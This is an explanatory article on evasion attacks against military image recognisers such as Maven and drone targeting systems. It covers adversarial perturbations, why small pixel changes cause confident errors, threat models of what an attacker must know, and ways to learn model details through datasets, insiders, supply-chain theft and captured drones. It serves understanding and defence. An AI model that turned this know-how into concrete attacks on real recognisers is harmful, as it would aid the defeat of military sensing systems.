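# Evasion Attacks on Military Image Classifiers: What the Attacker Needs to Know

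## Military image recognition and what an evasion attack is

Military image recognition is the use of software to find and identify objects such as tanks, ships and aircraft in camera and radar images. An older name for it is automatic target recognition (ATR). Newer systems use neural networks, mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers train a network by running it on many example images with known answers and adjusting the weights until its output mostly matches those answers. The weights then stay fixed when the network is used on new images.

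An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model so that the model makes a mistake. The alteration may be a change to the image file too faint for a person to notice, or a pattern on the side of a truck. The danger is disputed, largely because of disagreement over what the attacker has to know. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the research institute RAND, judged many attacks meant to hide objects infeasible in operations, partly because of how much knowledge the attacker needs. They thought older methods of concealment were often cheaper and more effective. In June 2026, Chapple reported in *Zebra Trucks* that Russian military vehicles in Ukraine carry bold patterns resembling the dazzle camouflage of the First World War. The paint may hide them from Ukrainian drones, but AI experts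 expected any vivid pattern to work only for a short time.

### From sensor to decision

Suppose a shore camera is pointed at a frigate, a mid-sized warship. The sensor turns the light into a grid of pixels, each stored as a number. In an ordinary 8-bit greyscale image, 0 is black and 255 is white. Software resizes the grid to fit the network, often rescales the numbers to lie between 0 and 1, and feeds them in. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the new numbers on. The last layer produces one raw score for each label on the network's list.

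Raw scores can take any value, so a final step called softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. For the raw score z_i of label i, the softmax probability is

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over all the labels. Suppose there are three labels, and the scores are 4 for frigate, 2 for cruise ship and 1 for fishing boat. The probabilities come to about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the software reports the label with the highest one, frigate. The figure of 0.84 is a product of the network's arithmetic. It carries no guarantee that such answers are right 84 times in 100, least of all when someone has tampered with the image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described small, deliberately chosen changes that lead models to wrong answers with high confidence, an effect they traced to the largely linear way in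 which networks add up their inputs.

The label then goes to a person or to another machine. An analyst may see a labelled box on a screen and confirm or reject it, or guidance software may steer towards the object without a person checking the label. Designers usually set a threshold, a probability below which the software reports nothing. An attacker can therefore keep an object from being reported by pushing its probability below the threshold, even if the top label stays the same.

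The network in this example is a classifier, which assigns one label to the whole image. A detector finds objects within an image, draws a box round each and labels it. *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, uses a popular detector called YOLOv3. For each candidate object, YOLOv3 returns the position and size of a box, an "objectness" score between 0 and 1 for whether the box holds any object, and a probability for the class. A detector can report that it found no objects, whereas a plain classifier always picks some label, even for a picture of open water.

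Military image classifiers can also work with infrared and radar images. The TNO experiments used a public American database of nine vehicles. Seven were Soviet-designed military types, such as the T-72 tank, and the other two were a pickup truck and a sport utility vehicle. Each drove in circles at distances of 1,000 to 5,000 metres while cameras recorded it in visible light by day and in mid-wave infrared by day and night. An infrared camera records heat, so a warm engine can stand out in darkness. In synthetic aperture radar (SAR), a radar on a moving platform sends out pulses and combines the echoes into one detailed image, even at night or through cloud. Radar research usually uses MSTAR, a collection from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA with ten classes of vehicle. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on radar target recognition, describes SAR images as noisy and low in contrast, and gives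 this as one reason radar classifiers are more sensitive to small changes than optical ones.

### Where armed forces use it

The best-documented military use of image recognition is Maven, a Pentagon programme that started in 2017. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute, Maven's computer-vision models find and label possible targets in satellite or drone video. Each possible target appears on the user's screen in a yellow box, and human analysts are responsible for checking the labels. Users can compare the available weapons and order the strike in the same interface. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quoted a Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and more than 100,000 in September. Another official credited the system with helping to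 strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran. Maven merges many kinds of intelligence, so the total doesn't measure how many strikes began with an image detection. Rozouvan, in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, reported that NATO's own version reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026.

The screens, the workflow, the contractors and the size of the budget are public, but less is public about the networks themselves. CSIS drew partly on unpublished documents from Palantir, which builds the platform. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, states in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that its models detect, identify and characterise objects in imagery and video. It lists matching or beating human accuracy as one of its objectives but gives no figures. Neither account gives the networks'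 design, training images or error rates. NGA also buys detections from industry. Maxar (2025), a satellite-imagery company, announced a contract to identify aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars automatically at many sites at once, so the broad object categories are public in that case.

A second use puts the recogniser aboard the weapon. The Hornet is an American-designed attack drone that Ukrainian units have flown against Russian supply trucks since spring 2025. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) reports that the drone identifies objects through its cameras, and that the operator sees on-screen prompts about each target's type and chooses which to engage. An analyst in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, a republished France 24 report, said the drone can recognise and select a truck without any link to the pilot. The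 two accounts do not quite agree. The manufacturer declined to comment on the piloting system, and the Ukrainian army did not answer. Even the drone's general specifications are unofficial, and Shumlianskyi took many of them from Russian studies of wreckage, which also means that Russia has been able to examine the hardware.

In public descriptions, "AI drones" can refer to quite different software. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) reports, citing Ukraine's ministry, that long-range drones analyse live video to identify military equipment in the final approach. That is recognition in the sense used above. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes a simpler kind of machine vision, in which the drone stores an image of a target and locks on to it, even if the target moves. Software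 that only follows a stored picture has no list of labels, so an attack designed to turn one label into another would not work on it.

### Evasion, poisoning and the attacker's aim

An evasion attack leaves the trained model unchanged, while a poisoning attack corrupts its training, for instance by slipping doctored examples into the training images so that the finished model has a weakness from the start. In *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) distinguish the two by whether the attacker can influence only the data that the model meets in use or the training data as well. In practice, a poisoner needs access to the supply of training data, perhaps years before the model goes into service, whereas an evader needs access to the scene or the image stream while the model is running. Defenders also treat the two separately. *AutoDetect* (2025), for example, deals only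 with spotting poisoning in military object detectors.

Evasion attacks can be digital or physical. Van Lier and colleagues used a digital attack, overlaying a faint pattern on the video frames. In a real operation, someone would need access to the camera or its output stream to do this. Painting a truck would be a physical attack, because it changes the scene before any camera records it.

Research on evasion began with spam filters in 2004. In 2013, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, by Biggio, Corona and colleagues, set out a systematic, gradient-based way to attack several common types of classifier. Later that year, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, showed that deep image networks have the same weakness. Hardly perceptible changes to a series of correctly recognised pictures made one network label them all "ostrich".

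What the attacker wants varies, and results for one aim say little about another. The least demanding aim is any error at all. If x is the image, r the change, f the classifier and y the true label, the attacker needs

f(x + r) ≠ y

and does not care which wrong label comes out. A frigate that the software reports as a destroyer satisfies this condition, though it may do the frigate's crew no good. A chosen error is stricter. Szegedy and colleagues posed it as a search for the smallest r such that

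f(x + r) = l

where l is the label that the attacker has picked and every pixel stays within its valid range. The frigate's crew might pick "cruise ship". In the earlier example, it would be enough to bring the raw score for frigate down from 4 to 3 and the score for cruise ship up from 2 to 3.5. The probabilities then become 0.36 and 0.59, and the label flips. Since a chosen error is also an error, the chosen kind can never be the easier of the two to produce.

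Against a detector, the attacker may want the object to vanish. Van Lier and colleagues wrote this condition as an empty output, O(x + r) = ∅, where O is the detector's final list of boxes. The operator then has no wrong label to question, but they point out that the absence of any boxes may raise suspicion if the detector normally also marks people and ordinary cars. An attacker can also try to make a detector report objects that do not exist.

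Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, tested adversarial patches, visible patterns computed to mislead a model, on the hulls of uncrewed attack vessels approaching a coast. The patches suppressed detection in up to 29% of attempts but never made a hostile vessel pass as a benign one. This difference matters to the defender because a boat the camera misses may still show on radar, and the mismatch is a warning. Physical disguise, by contrast, could get past both the camera check and a radar check for the vessel's presence.

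The literature uses the word "targeted" inconsistently. Many papers call an attack "targeted" if it aims for a chosen error, and van Lier and colleagues count vanishing as targeted too. Biggio and Roli use the word for an attack on particular inputs, whatever error results. They call the error "specific" if the attacker chooses it and "generic" if any error will do.

### How researchers measure an attack

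Most attacks start from the model's loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. A common version is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label. For the frigate image, this loss is 0.17 before the attack and 1.02 after it. The gradient is the direction in which small changes to the pixels raise the loss fastest. Suppose brightening one pixel by one step would raise the loss by 0.002, and brightening its neighbour would lower it by 0.001. The gradient then has a positive entry for the first pixel and a negative entry for the second, so the attacker brightens the first and darkens the second. The attacker uses the same calculus as training, but adjusts the image while keeping the model's weights fixed.

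The perturbation budget, often written as ε (epsilon), is the largest change allowed. With a budget of 8/255 per pixel, a pixel of brightness 120 can be changed to any value from 112 to 128. Van Lier and colleagues tried budgets from 4/255 to 11/255 and chose 8/255 because the pattern became easier to see from 9/255. They add that a trained operator might notice it even at 8/255. Other researchers limit or report the change over the whole image. The altered photographs of Szegedy and colleagues differed from the originals by an average of 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or under two brightness steps in 255. Individual pixels could change by more than that, so this average can't be compared directly with a per-pixel budget.

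Accuracy is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly. *ARMOR* defines robustness as the accuracy that remains under a standard attack with a stated budget. The attack is PGD (projected gradient descent), which takes small steps along the gradient and trims the result back to the budget after each step.

The fooling rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, measures the same events from the attacker's side, as the share of attacked inputs that the model gets wrong. In *SRAW-Attack* (2026), PGD with full knowledge of the model succeeded on about 73% of MSTAR radar images on average across eight networks, with individual networks ranging from 60% to 82%. A fooling rate means little without the error rate before the attack, because a model with 80% accuracy already gets 20% of images wrong, and only some studies exclude those images from the count.

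Detectors need a different score because they can miss an object, report one that isn't there, or put the box in the wrong place. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Mean average precision (mAP) combines the two over a range of confidence thresholds and averages the result over the classes, giving a score from 0 to 1. Van Lier and colleagues counted a box as right if it overlapped the true one by at least half, measured as shared area divided by combined area. Their detector scored 0.55 on daytime infrared video. Adding a single faint pattern to every frame, computed with full knowledge of the detector, cut the score to 0.07. Random noise under the same limit on strength left it at 0.55, so the damage came from the particular pattern, not the amount of change.

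The 0.55 is an average of scores that range from 0.86 for vehicles at 1,000 metres to 0.10 at 4,500 metres, where the detector barely worked even without an attack. A lower mAP also does not necessarily mean that the detector finds fewer vehicles. In the trials with different budgets, a pattern at 4/255 cut the mAP from 0.59 to 0.39, but the detector still found 72% of the vehicles, compared with 70% when there was no pattern. With a pattern at 8/255, it found only 4%.

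## Why a change too small to see can cause a confident error

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks respond to small changes in an almost linear way, so in an image with thousands of pixels, thousands of tiny effects can all push in the same direction. When Szegedy and colleagues first reported the weakness in 2013, the suspected cause was instead the complexity of deep networks, since a highly nonlinear function might hide odd errors anywhere between the images it had learned from.

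### How small changes add up

Take a classifier with only two labels, "military" and "civilian", that computes a single score from n pixels:

s(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_n x_n + b

Here x_i is the brightness of pixel i on a scale from 0 to 1, w_i is its weight and b is a constant. A positive score means "military". The logistic function, which is softmax for the case of two labels, turns the score into a probability:

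p(military) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

An attacker now adds a change η_i to each pixel, and no change may exceed the budget ε. The score shifts by the sum of all the products w_i η_i. Since each pixel contributes separately, the attacker can deal with the pixels one at a time, darkening each one with a positive weight by ε and brightening each one with a negative weight by ε. Every pixel then lowers the score by ε|w_i|, and no permitted change can do more. The largest possible shift is therefore

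ε (|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_n|) = ε m n

where m is the average size of a weight. The budget limits each pixel, but the shift grows with the number of pixels, as long as the weights do not shrink to match.

Suppose the image has 10,000 pixels, every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02, and the budget is 8/255, or eight brightness steps per pixel. The unaltered image has a score of +2, which gives an 88% probability of "military". The absolute weights add up to 200, so the worst change lowers the score by 200 × 8/255 = 6.27. The new score of −4.27 gives "civilian" a probability of about 98.6%, higher than the 88% for the correct label before the change. Three brightness steps per pixel would be enough to flip the label. In an image of 100 pixels with weights of the same size, all eight steps would shift the score by only 0.06.

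Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel gets brighter or darker, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is 0.02 × 8/255 × √10,000, or about 0.06. This is a hundredth of the aligned shift and leaves the probability of "military" between 87% and 89%. The same cancelling would explain why random noise did not harm the infrared detector that van Lier and colleagues attacked. It also makes training on random noise a poor defense. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with random noise added to every pixel, and it still misread 86.2% of attacked digits, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

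In this example, the attacker's only advantage over the coin toss is knowing the signs of the weights, and knowing some of them can be enough. If the attacker gets a share q of the signs right, the shift is 6.27 × (2q − 1). Flipping the label takes a shift of 2, so the attacker needs about 66% of the signs, where guessing would get 50%. A real network has no single list of weights, so the 66% is not an estimate for any real system.

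Ordinary images do not cause such swings, because their light and dark areas have little to do with the pattern of plus and minus signs. Goodfellow and colleagues called the effect "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding messages in pictures. The model reacts to a faint signal that matches its weights while hardly reacting to much stronger signals that don't.

Designers build deep networks largely from linear or nearly linear parts because they are easier to train. Close to a given image, the gradient therefore acts like a linear classifier's weights. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to attack images in a single step, moving every pixel by ε according to the sign of its gradient. On a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, where the derivation above is exact, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The same attack produced the 89.4% figure for a deeper network.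 Both tests used a budget of 0.25, far above 8/255, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people could still read them. When the researchers gradually increased ε, the network's raw scores changed almost linearly.

The linear account has not held up in its strict form. Many networks are piecewise linear, which means that they divide the space of possible images into regions and apply one linear formula within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its attacked copy lie in different regions, so a single formula does not explain the attack. It also found that the path between them crosses more regions than a path in a random direction. Small effects can still add up across several regions, and the success of one-step attacks suggests that they often do.

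### Why the confidence score gives no warning

The logistic and softmax functions compute confidence from the raw scores alone, so they don't measure whether the image resembles the training images. A linear score keeps growing as the image moves further in the direction of the weights, and the confidence grows with it.

Engineers call a model calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that networks tend to be overconfident. One correction divides all the raw scores by a constant T. With T = 2, the genuine image in the example drops from 88% to 73%, and the attacked image drops from 98.6% to 89%. The attacked image keeps the higher confidence whatever the value of T, so no minimum-confidence rule could accept the genuine image and reject the attacked one.

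Measured confidence in wrong answers is similarly high. In the digit test of Goodfellow and colleagues, the deeper network's average confidence in its mistakes was 97.6%. Another network averaged 96.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. A network trained partly on attacked digits made far fewer mistakes, but its average confidence in them was still 81.4%. When shown images of pure random noise, an ordinarily trained digit network assigned more than 50% probability to some digit for 98% of them.

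Some models lose confidence when an attack fools them. A radial basis function (RBF) network responds strongly only to inputs close to stored reference points. One such network misread 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits, so a confidence threshold would have caught most of them. But RBF units do not generalise well to new images. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper models of a related kind, every one that resisted attack did badly on its own training images.

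An attacker who only wants to push an object below the reporting threshold can do so by lowering the classifier's confidence, without causing a confident error. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) describes how to generate images that a network labels correctly but with little confidence, though the images are meant to improve training.

### Why training leaves the weakness in place

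The linear argument takes the weights as given, so it does not explain why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit with a faint pattern. Deep networks can represent functions that resist small changes, but ordinary training does not require this resistance. Researchers disagree about what kind of function it produces instead. Gorton and Lewis wrote in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) that there was still no consensus on the basic mechanism.

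One answer is that the faint patterns are useful. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature f as any number f(x) computed from an image x. With two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, meaning it tends to point to the right label. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network will learn a predictive texture as readily as the shape of a gun barrel, even if no person would notice the texture.

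Ilyas and colleagues tested this by deliberately mislabelling images. They altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly, until a standard network assigned it to another class, and then stored it under that wrong class, so a picture that any person would call a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. When they had picked the wrong classes at random, the new network got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. The faint changes were almost the only useful link between the training images and their labels, so they must contain patterns that help to identify real cats. Traces of visible features may explain a small part of the result. In a stricter version, all images of one class received the same wrong label, so anything visible would steer the network to a wrong answer,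 but it still got 43.7% right.

This is strong evidence that such features exist, but not that every attack uses them. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge other causes and cite attacks built to avoid useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these cases "adversarial bugs", meaning flaws specific to one set of weights. The difference matters to an attacker who cannot see the target model, because other networks are likely to learn the same predictive pattern but may not have the same bug.

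Another explanation is a shortage of training data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, showed that even in a simple mathematical model, learning to resist attacks can take far more examples than learning to be accurate, whatever the training method or type of network. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) works through a case in which one example is enough for accuracy, but resistance takes a number that grows with the square root of the number of pixels, which is 100 for a 10,000-pixel image. Weights estimated from a single example contain a random error at every pixel, which adds to the sum of the absolute weights. These errors cancel on ordinary images, but an attacker can line up a change with all of them. Averaging over more examples makes the errors smaller.

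Schmidt and colleagues found a similar gap in experiments on popular image collections. If they are right, military recognisers should be especially vulnerable, because their training images are often repetitive. Van Lier and colleagues trained on only every fifteenth video frame, since neighbouring frames contained almost nothing new. But more images may not close the gap. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) argues that extra data can widen the gap between resistant and ordinary models.

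Gorton and Lewis propose that the cause is superposition, in which a layer of the network represents more features than it has neurons. The features have to overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. These overlaps are harmless on ordinary images, but an attacker can change many overlapping features slightly until their combined effect outweighs the feature that matters. The small changes add up across features just as they did across the 10,000 pixels. In a toy network that represented 100 features with 20 neurons, more superposition generally meant more vulnerability, and training on attacked inputs reduced the superposition. In ResNet18, a real image network, they could test only whether this training reduced superposition, and they could measure superposition only indirectly. Their causal evidence is therefore good for toy networks but only suggestive for real ones. *Adversarial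 Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also links attacks to these overlaps.

A geometric approach measures a trained network's decision boundary, the set of images at which two labels tie for the highest score. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) did this for 100 CIFAR-10 images. For each image, they searched for the smallest change that reached the boundary, then for the smallest change at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly, and the boundary usually stayed close between those directions too. For an ordinarily trained network, even the fiftieth change was hard to see. This counts against Szegedy and colleagues' suggestion that misleading images sit in rare, isolated pockets, and it means that an attacker has many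 different faint patterns to choose from. Training on attacked images moved the boundary further away and made it flatter. The training method mattered much more than the network's design or accuracy.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the regions on either side of the boundary. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was over 90% confident of a chosen class, and repeated this to collect many samples. They then estimated in how many independent directions the samples varied, using

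d = (λ_1 + λ_2 + …)² / (λ_1² + λ_2² + …)

where each λ is the variance along one direction. If all the variation lies in one direction, d is 1, and if it is spread evenly, d equals the total number of directions. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Real photographs of one class had a d of about 10, but the images that a standard network confidently assigned to that class had a d of about 3,060. Such a region fills nearly the whole space of images, so any picture of a dog lies close to something that the network confidently calls a cat.

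Among 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had confident regions with fewer dimensions, though even the most resistant had about 250. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because training on attacked images could improve resistance and reduce the number of dimensions independently.

### When "too small to see" matters

Researchers use a budget of 8/255 as a stand-in for what a person would notice. It limits the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any one pixel value. Another common measure, the L2 norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The aligned change in the 10,000-pixel example has an L2 norm of 3.14. Turning ten black pixels white has almost the same L2 norm, 3.16, but it produces ten bright dots instead of a faint texture over the whole picture. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) adds that a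 slight rotation can be a very large change by these measures, even though people can hardly tell the rotated image from the original.

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared the whole family of pixel p-norms with the judgements of human volunteers, and none matched. Of the 32 papers it surveyed, 27 still used one, half of them because earlier papers had. Two changes with the same budget can also look very different. *VeilLens* (2026) compared two attacks with a budget of 8/255 using LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. One attack scored 7.7 times as high as the other, mainly because it altered 99.3% of the pixels instead of 61.3%.

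Tests with viewers do not agree on how large a change must be before people notice it. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), people who judged pairs of original and altered photographs did no better than chance at a budget of 4/255, but were right 60.8% of the time at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, found that people almost always missed the smallest changes but noticed those at 4/255 and 8/255 fairly consistently. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), viewers who saw one image at a time spotted only 42% of the altered ones at 16/255. That study also asked people to pick the more heavily altered half of 40 images, all made with the same budget. They picked 84% of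 the images from one attack and about 30% of those from two others. The attack and the viewing task evidently matter as much as the budget. Van Lier and colleagues relied on their own inspection of the images to judge visibility, so we do not know how often a trained operator would notice their pattern.

Suya, Suri and colleagues write in *SoK* that attackers accept a budget "to avoid raising suspicion", which matters only if a person sees the image. An analyst who confirms boxes on a screen might notice a strange texture. If a drone selects a truck without any link to its pilot, nobody sees the image before the strike, and the attacker can use a much stronger change. In the linear example, doubling the budget to 16/255 doubles the shift, so the attacker needs to get only about 58% of the signs right instead of 66%. When nobody is looking, a more visible change can make up for missing knowledge,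 and a robustness score measured at 8/255 will be too high.

Even when people look at an image and don't notice the change, it can sway their judgement, as Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. Software may detect changes that people miss. Van Lier and colleagues point out that their pattern adds fine detail that a camera's optics would normally blur away. That detail could show up in an analysis of the image's spatial frequencies, or as a larger file after lossless compression.

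## What an attacker may know, and how it could be learned

A threat model states an attacker's goal, abilities and knowledge. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, treats it as part of any claim that a model can withstand attack, because without one nobody can prove the claim wrong. "Our ship recogniser is robust" is too vague to test. An experiment could refute the claim that an attacker who has the weights and may change each pixel by up to 8/255 cannot make the recogniser label a frigate as a cruise ship. Researchers often leave the attacker's knowledge vague. *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples* (2024) describes it as long neglected in papers on both attacks and defences, which makes their results hard to compare.

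The American standards institute NIST (2025) lists six attacker abilities in AI 100-2, its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. An evasion attacker needs control over the data the model receives in use, and may also be able to query the model and see its outputs. The other four concern the training data, its labels, the source code and the model itself, and matter mainly for poisoning. NIST adds that being able to read the data, code or parameters can be crucial even for an attacker who cannot alter them.

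A common definition of robustness, which Carlini and colleagues give, leaves knowledge out. It is the average, over many test images x with true labels y, of

max L(f(x′), y), taken over every x′ with D(x, x′) < ε

where f is the model, L is the loss, x′ is the altered image and D measures how far x′ is from x. The goal determines L, and the attacker's ability determines D and ε. The maximum is the worst change that exists, whether or not anyone can find it. Knowledge decides how close a real attacker comes to it. In the linear example with 10,000 pixels, an attacker who got 75% of the signs right would achieve half of the largest possible shift.

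### What there is to know

The architecture is the arrangement of layers in which a network uses its weights. An attacker with both the weights and the architecture can run an exact copy of the network and compute its gradient for any image. An attacker with only the architecture can train a substitute model of the same design. Knowing the training data also helps, because networks trained on similar images tend to learn the same faint but useful patterns.

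Preprocessing is everything the software does to an image before the network receives it. Suppose the software halves the width and height of each frame by averaging blocks of two by two pixels. If the attacker has brightened and darkened alternate pixels by eight steps in a chessboard pattern, every block still averages to its original value and the attack has no effect.

How much an attacker can learn by querying the model depends on what the model returns. For the frigate image, it might return only the label "frigate", the label with its probability of 0.84, or the probabilities for all three ships. If a small change to the image lowers the probability from 0.84 to 0.80, an attacker who sees the probability knows that the change helped, but one who sees only the label cannot tell until the label changes.

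Facts about the sensor include its resolution, viewing angle and waveband. If each pixel covers 10 centimetres, a seven-metre truck is 70 pixels long. At 50 centimetres per pixel it is only 14, and details in its paint smaller than a pixel blur together. A pattern on the door is invisible from directly overhead, and a pattern of colours may not show up in infrared.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives a similar list of what a defender might reveal or keep secret, adding the training algorithm and any random numbers the model uses while running, but leaving out facts about the sensor. Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers studying these attacks commonly assume, often without saying so, that the attacker edits the model's input directly and so can ignore the camera.

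A real attacker will probably know only some details of the classifier. Zhang and colleagues describe full knowledge and no knowledge as the ends of a spectrum, and expect an opponent to do reconnaissance before designing an attack. In their test on small photographs, an attacker without the weights, architecture or training data still did most of the damage that a fully informed attacker did.

### Four axes and the gaps between them

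Suya and colleagues classified 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers from papers that appeared between 2014 and 2023. All of these attackers lack the weights, so the classification depends on what else they have. It uses four axes:

- **Query access:** whether the attacker can try inputs on the target and adjust them before the real attack.
- **Detail of the answers:** the label alone, the scores of the top few labels, or the scores of all labels.
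- **Quality of the attacker's data:** whether its images and labels overlap with those of the target's training data completely, partly or not at all.
- **Quantity of the attacker's data:** whether there is enough to train a useful model.

An attacker who can't query the target sees none of its answers, so the axes give 24 combinations. Suya and colleagues found no published attack for 12 of them. In eight of those 12, the attacker has plenty of data, but the data overlap with the target's only partly or not at all. They call this "perhaps the most relevant practical scenario". An army is likely to be in this position, because it can take thousands of pictures of its own trucks with its own drones but doesn't have the opponent's images, cameras or list of labels. The part of the table with the most published attacks covers a much easier case, in which the attacker has no query access but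 can download a ready-made model whose training data match the target's.

The empty cells mark attacks that researchers have not studied, so they are not evidence that such attacks would fail. However, adapting existing methods may not be enough. Many commercial services return just a few top scores, but only one earlier attack was designed specifically for such targets. Suya and colleagues built a better one, but an attack that used only the label mostly beat it. More information should never hurt an attacker, so this result suggests that the methods are immature.

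### Two meanings of "black-box"

Zhang and colleagues define a black-box attack as one in which the attacker has no access to the target model and must build a stand-in. By contrast, *White- vs. Black-Box Attacks*, in the documentation of HEART, a software library for testing models, describes an attacker who has no inside information but "can submit inputs to the model and observe its output", and it measures attacks mainly by the number of queries they need. *Evasion Attacks* (Farrell, 2023), a briefing from the American weapons laboratory Sandia, also defines the term by the ability to see inputs and outputs.

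A black-box attack by queries might take thousands of tries against the target, while one by transfer has to work on the target without being tested on it first. A report that "black-box attacks succeed" is therefore of little use to a commander who doesn't know which kind was tested.

NIST's definition of a black-box attacker covers those with and without query access: the attacker has minimal knowledge or none, and "might have query access". NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind because they use interfaces that are readily available for normal use. That fairly describes attacks on a commercial image-labelling service that anyone can pay to use, but not on a recogniser on a military network or inside a drone, where outsiders have no such interface.

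NIST's grey-box category, for attackers with partial knowledge, can also be misleading. It includes an attacker who has the model and its parameters but not the training data. For evasion, this attacker is about as dangerous as one with full knowledge, because computing the gradient for a given image doesn't require the training data. An engineer who copied a working network from a crashed drone would be in this position.

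### How a state could find out

Public sources are the easiest for an attacker to use. In another Sandia study, *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) explain that most organisations find it hard and expensive to collect and label enough data, so they rely on public or commercial datasets. Developers also often start from pre-trained models downloaded from public repositories. An attacker can download the same images and base model. Researchers use the MSTAR radar images and YOLO detectors in this way, but their popularity in research does not prove that any fielded system was built with them.

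Insiders could supply what is not public, such as the weights file, the preprocessing code or the list of labels. Smith and Ingram consider the data stage particularly vulnerable to insiders and to attacks through suppliers. They also describe a theft through the software supply chain in late 2022, when attackers uploaded a malicious package to the main public index of Python software under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building neural networks. The package collected and sent out user names, system details and files from the user's home directory, which on a developer's machine could easily include model files. The case involved civilian software, so it shows that this route exists but not that a state has used it to steal a military recogniser.

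A spy with that kind of access may have little need for an evasion attack. Smith and Ingram judge that a cyber attack on the AI part of a system is often more practical than an attack that uses gradients. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that an intruder who can alter pixels inside a military network could do more destructive things there.

An attacker can also learn about a model by querying it. In model extraction, the attacker uses the model's outputs to replicate it, and in model inversion, to reconstruct its training data. Smith and Ingram cite work from 2015 that recovered recognisable faces from a face recognition model. Against a military system, though, the attacker first needs a way to submit queries, which captured hardware may provide.

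The war in Ukraine has produced the most detailed public evidence of capture. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times report, describes a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Operators had sent a Molniya drone towards a petrol station, where, according to Ukrainian officers and experts, it was to choose its exact target itself, most likely propane tanks. The drone carried a Jetson Orin, a small commercial Nvidia computer, and its contents were not encrypted. Ukrainian officials said they could view the terrain images the drone used to navigate and code that showed which types of target it had been trained to recognise. Modules from test drones that came down intact were also unencrypted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

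If the officials are right, Ukraine has at least part of the recogniser's list of labels. The reports do not mention weights, but the drones had no antennas, so the recogniser must have run on board, with its weights stored there. It is not publicly known whether investigators extracted the weights in usable form. One Ukrainian drone expert told Kramer that the drone had been "trained in virtual reality", which, if correct, suggests that at least some of its training images were simulated.

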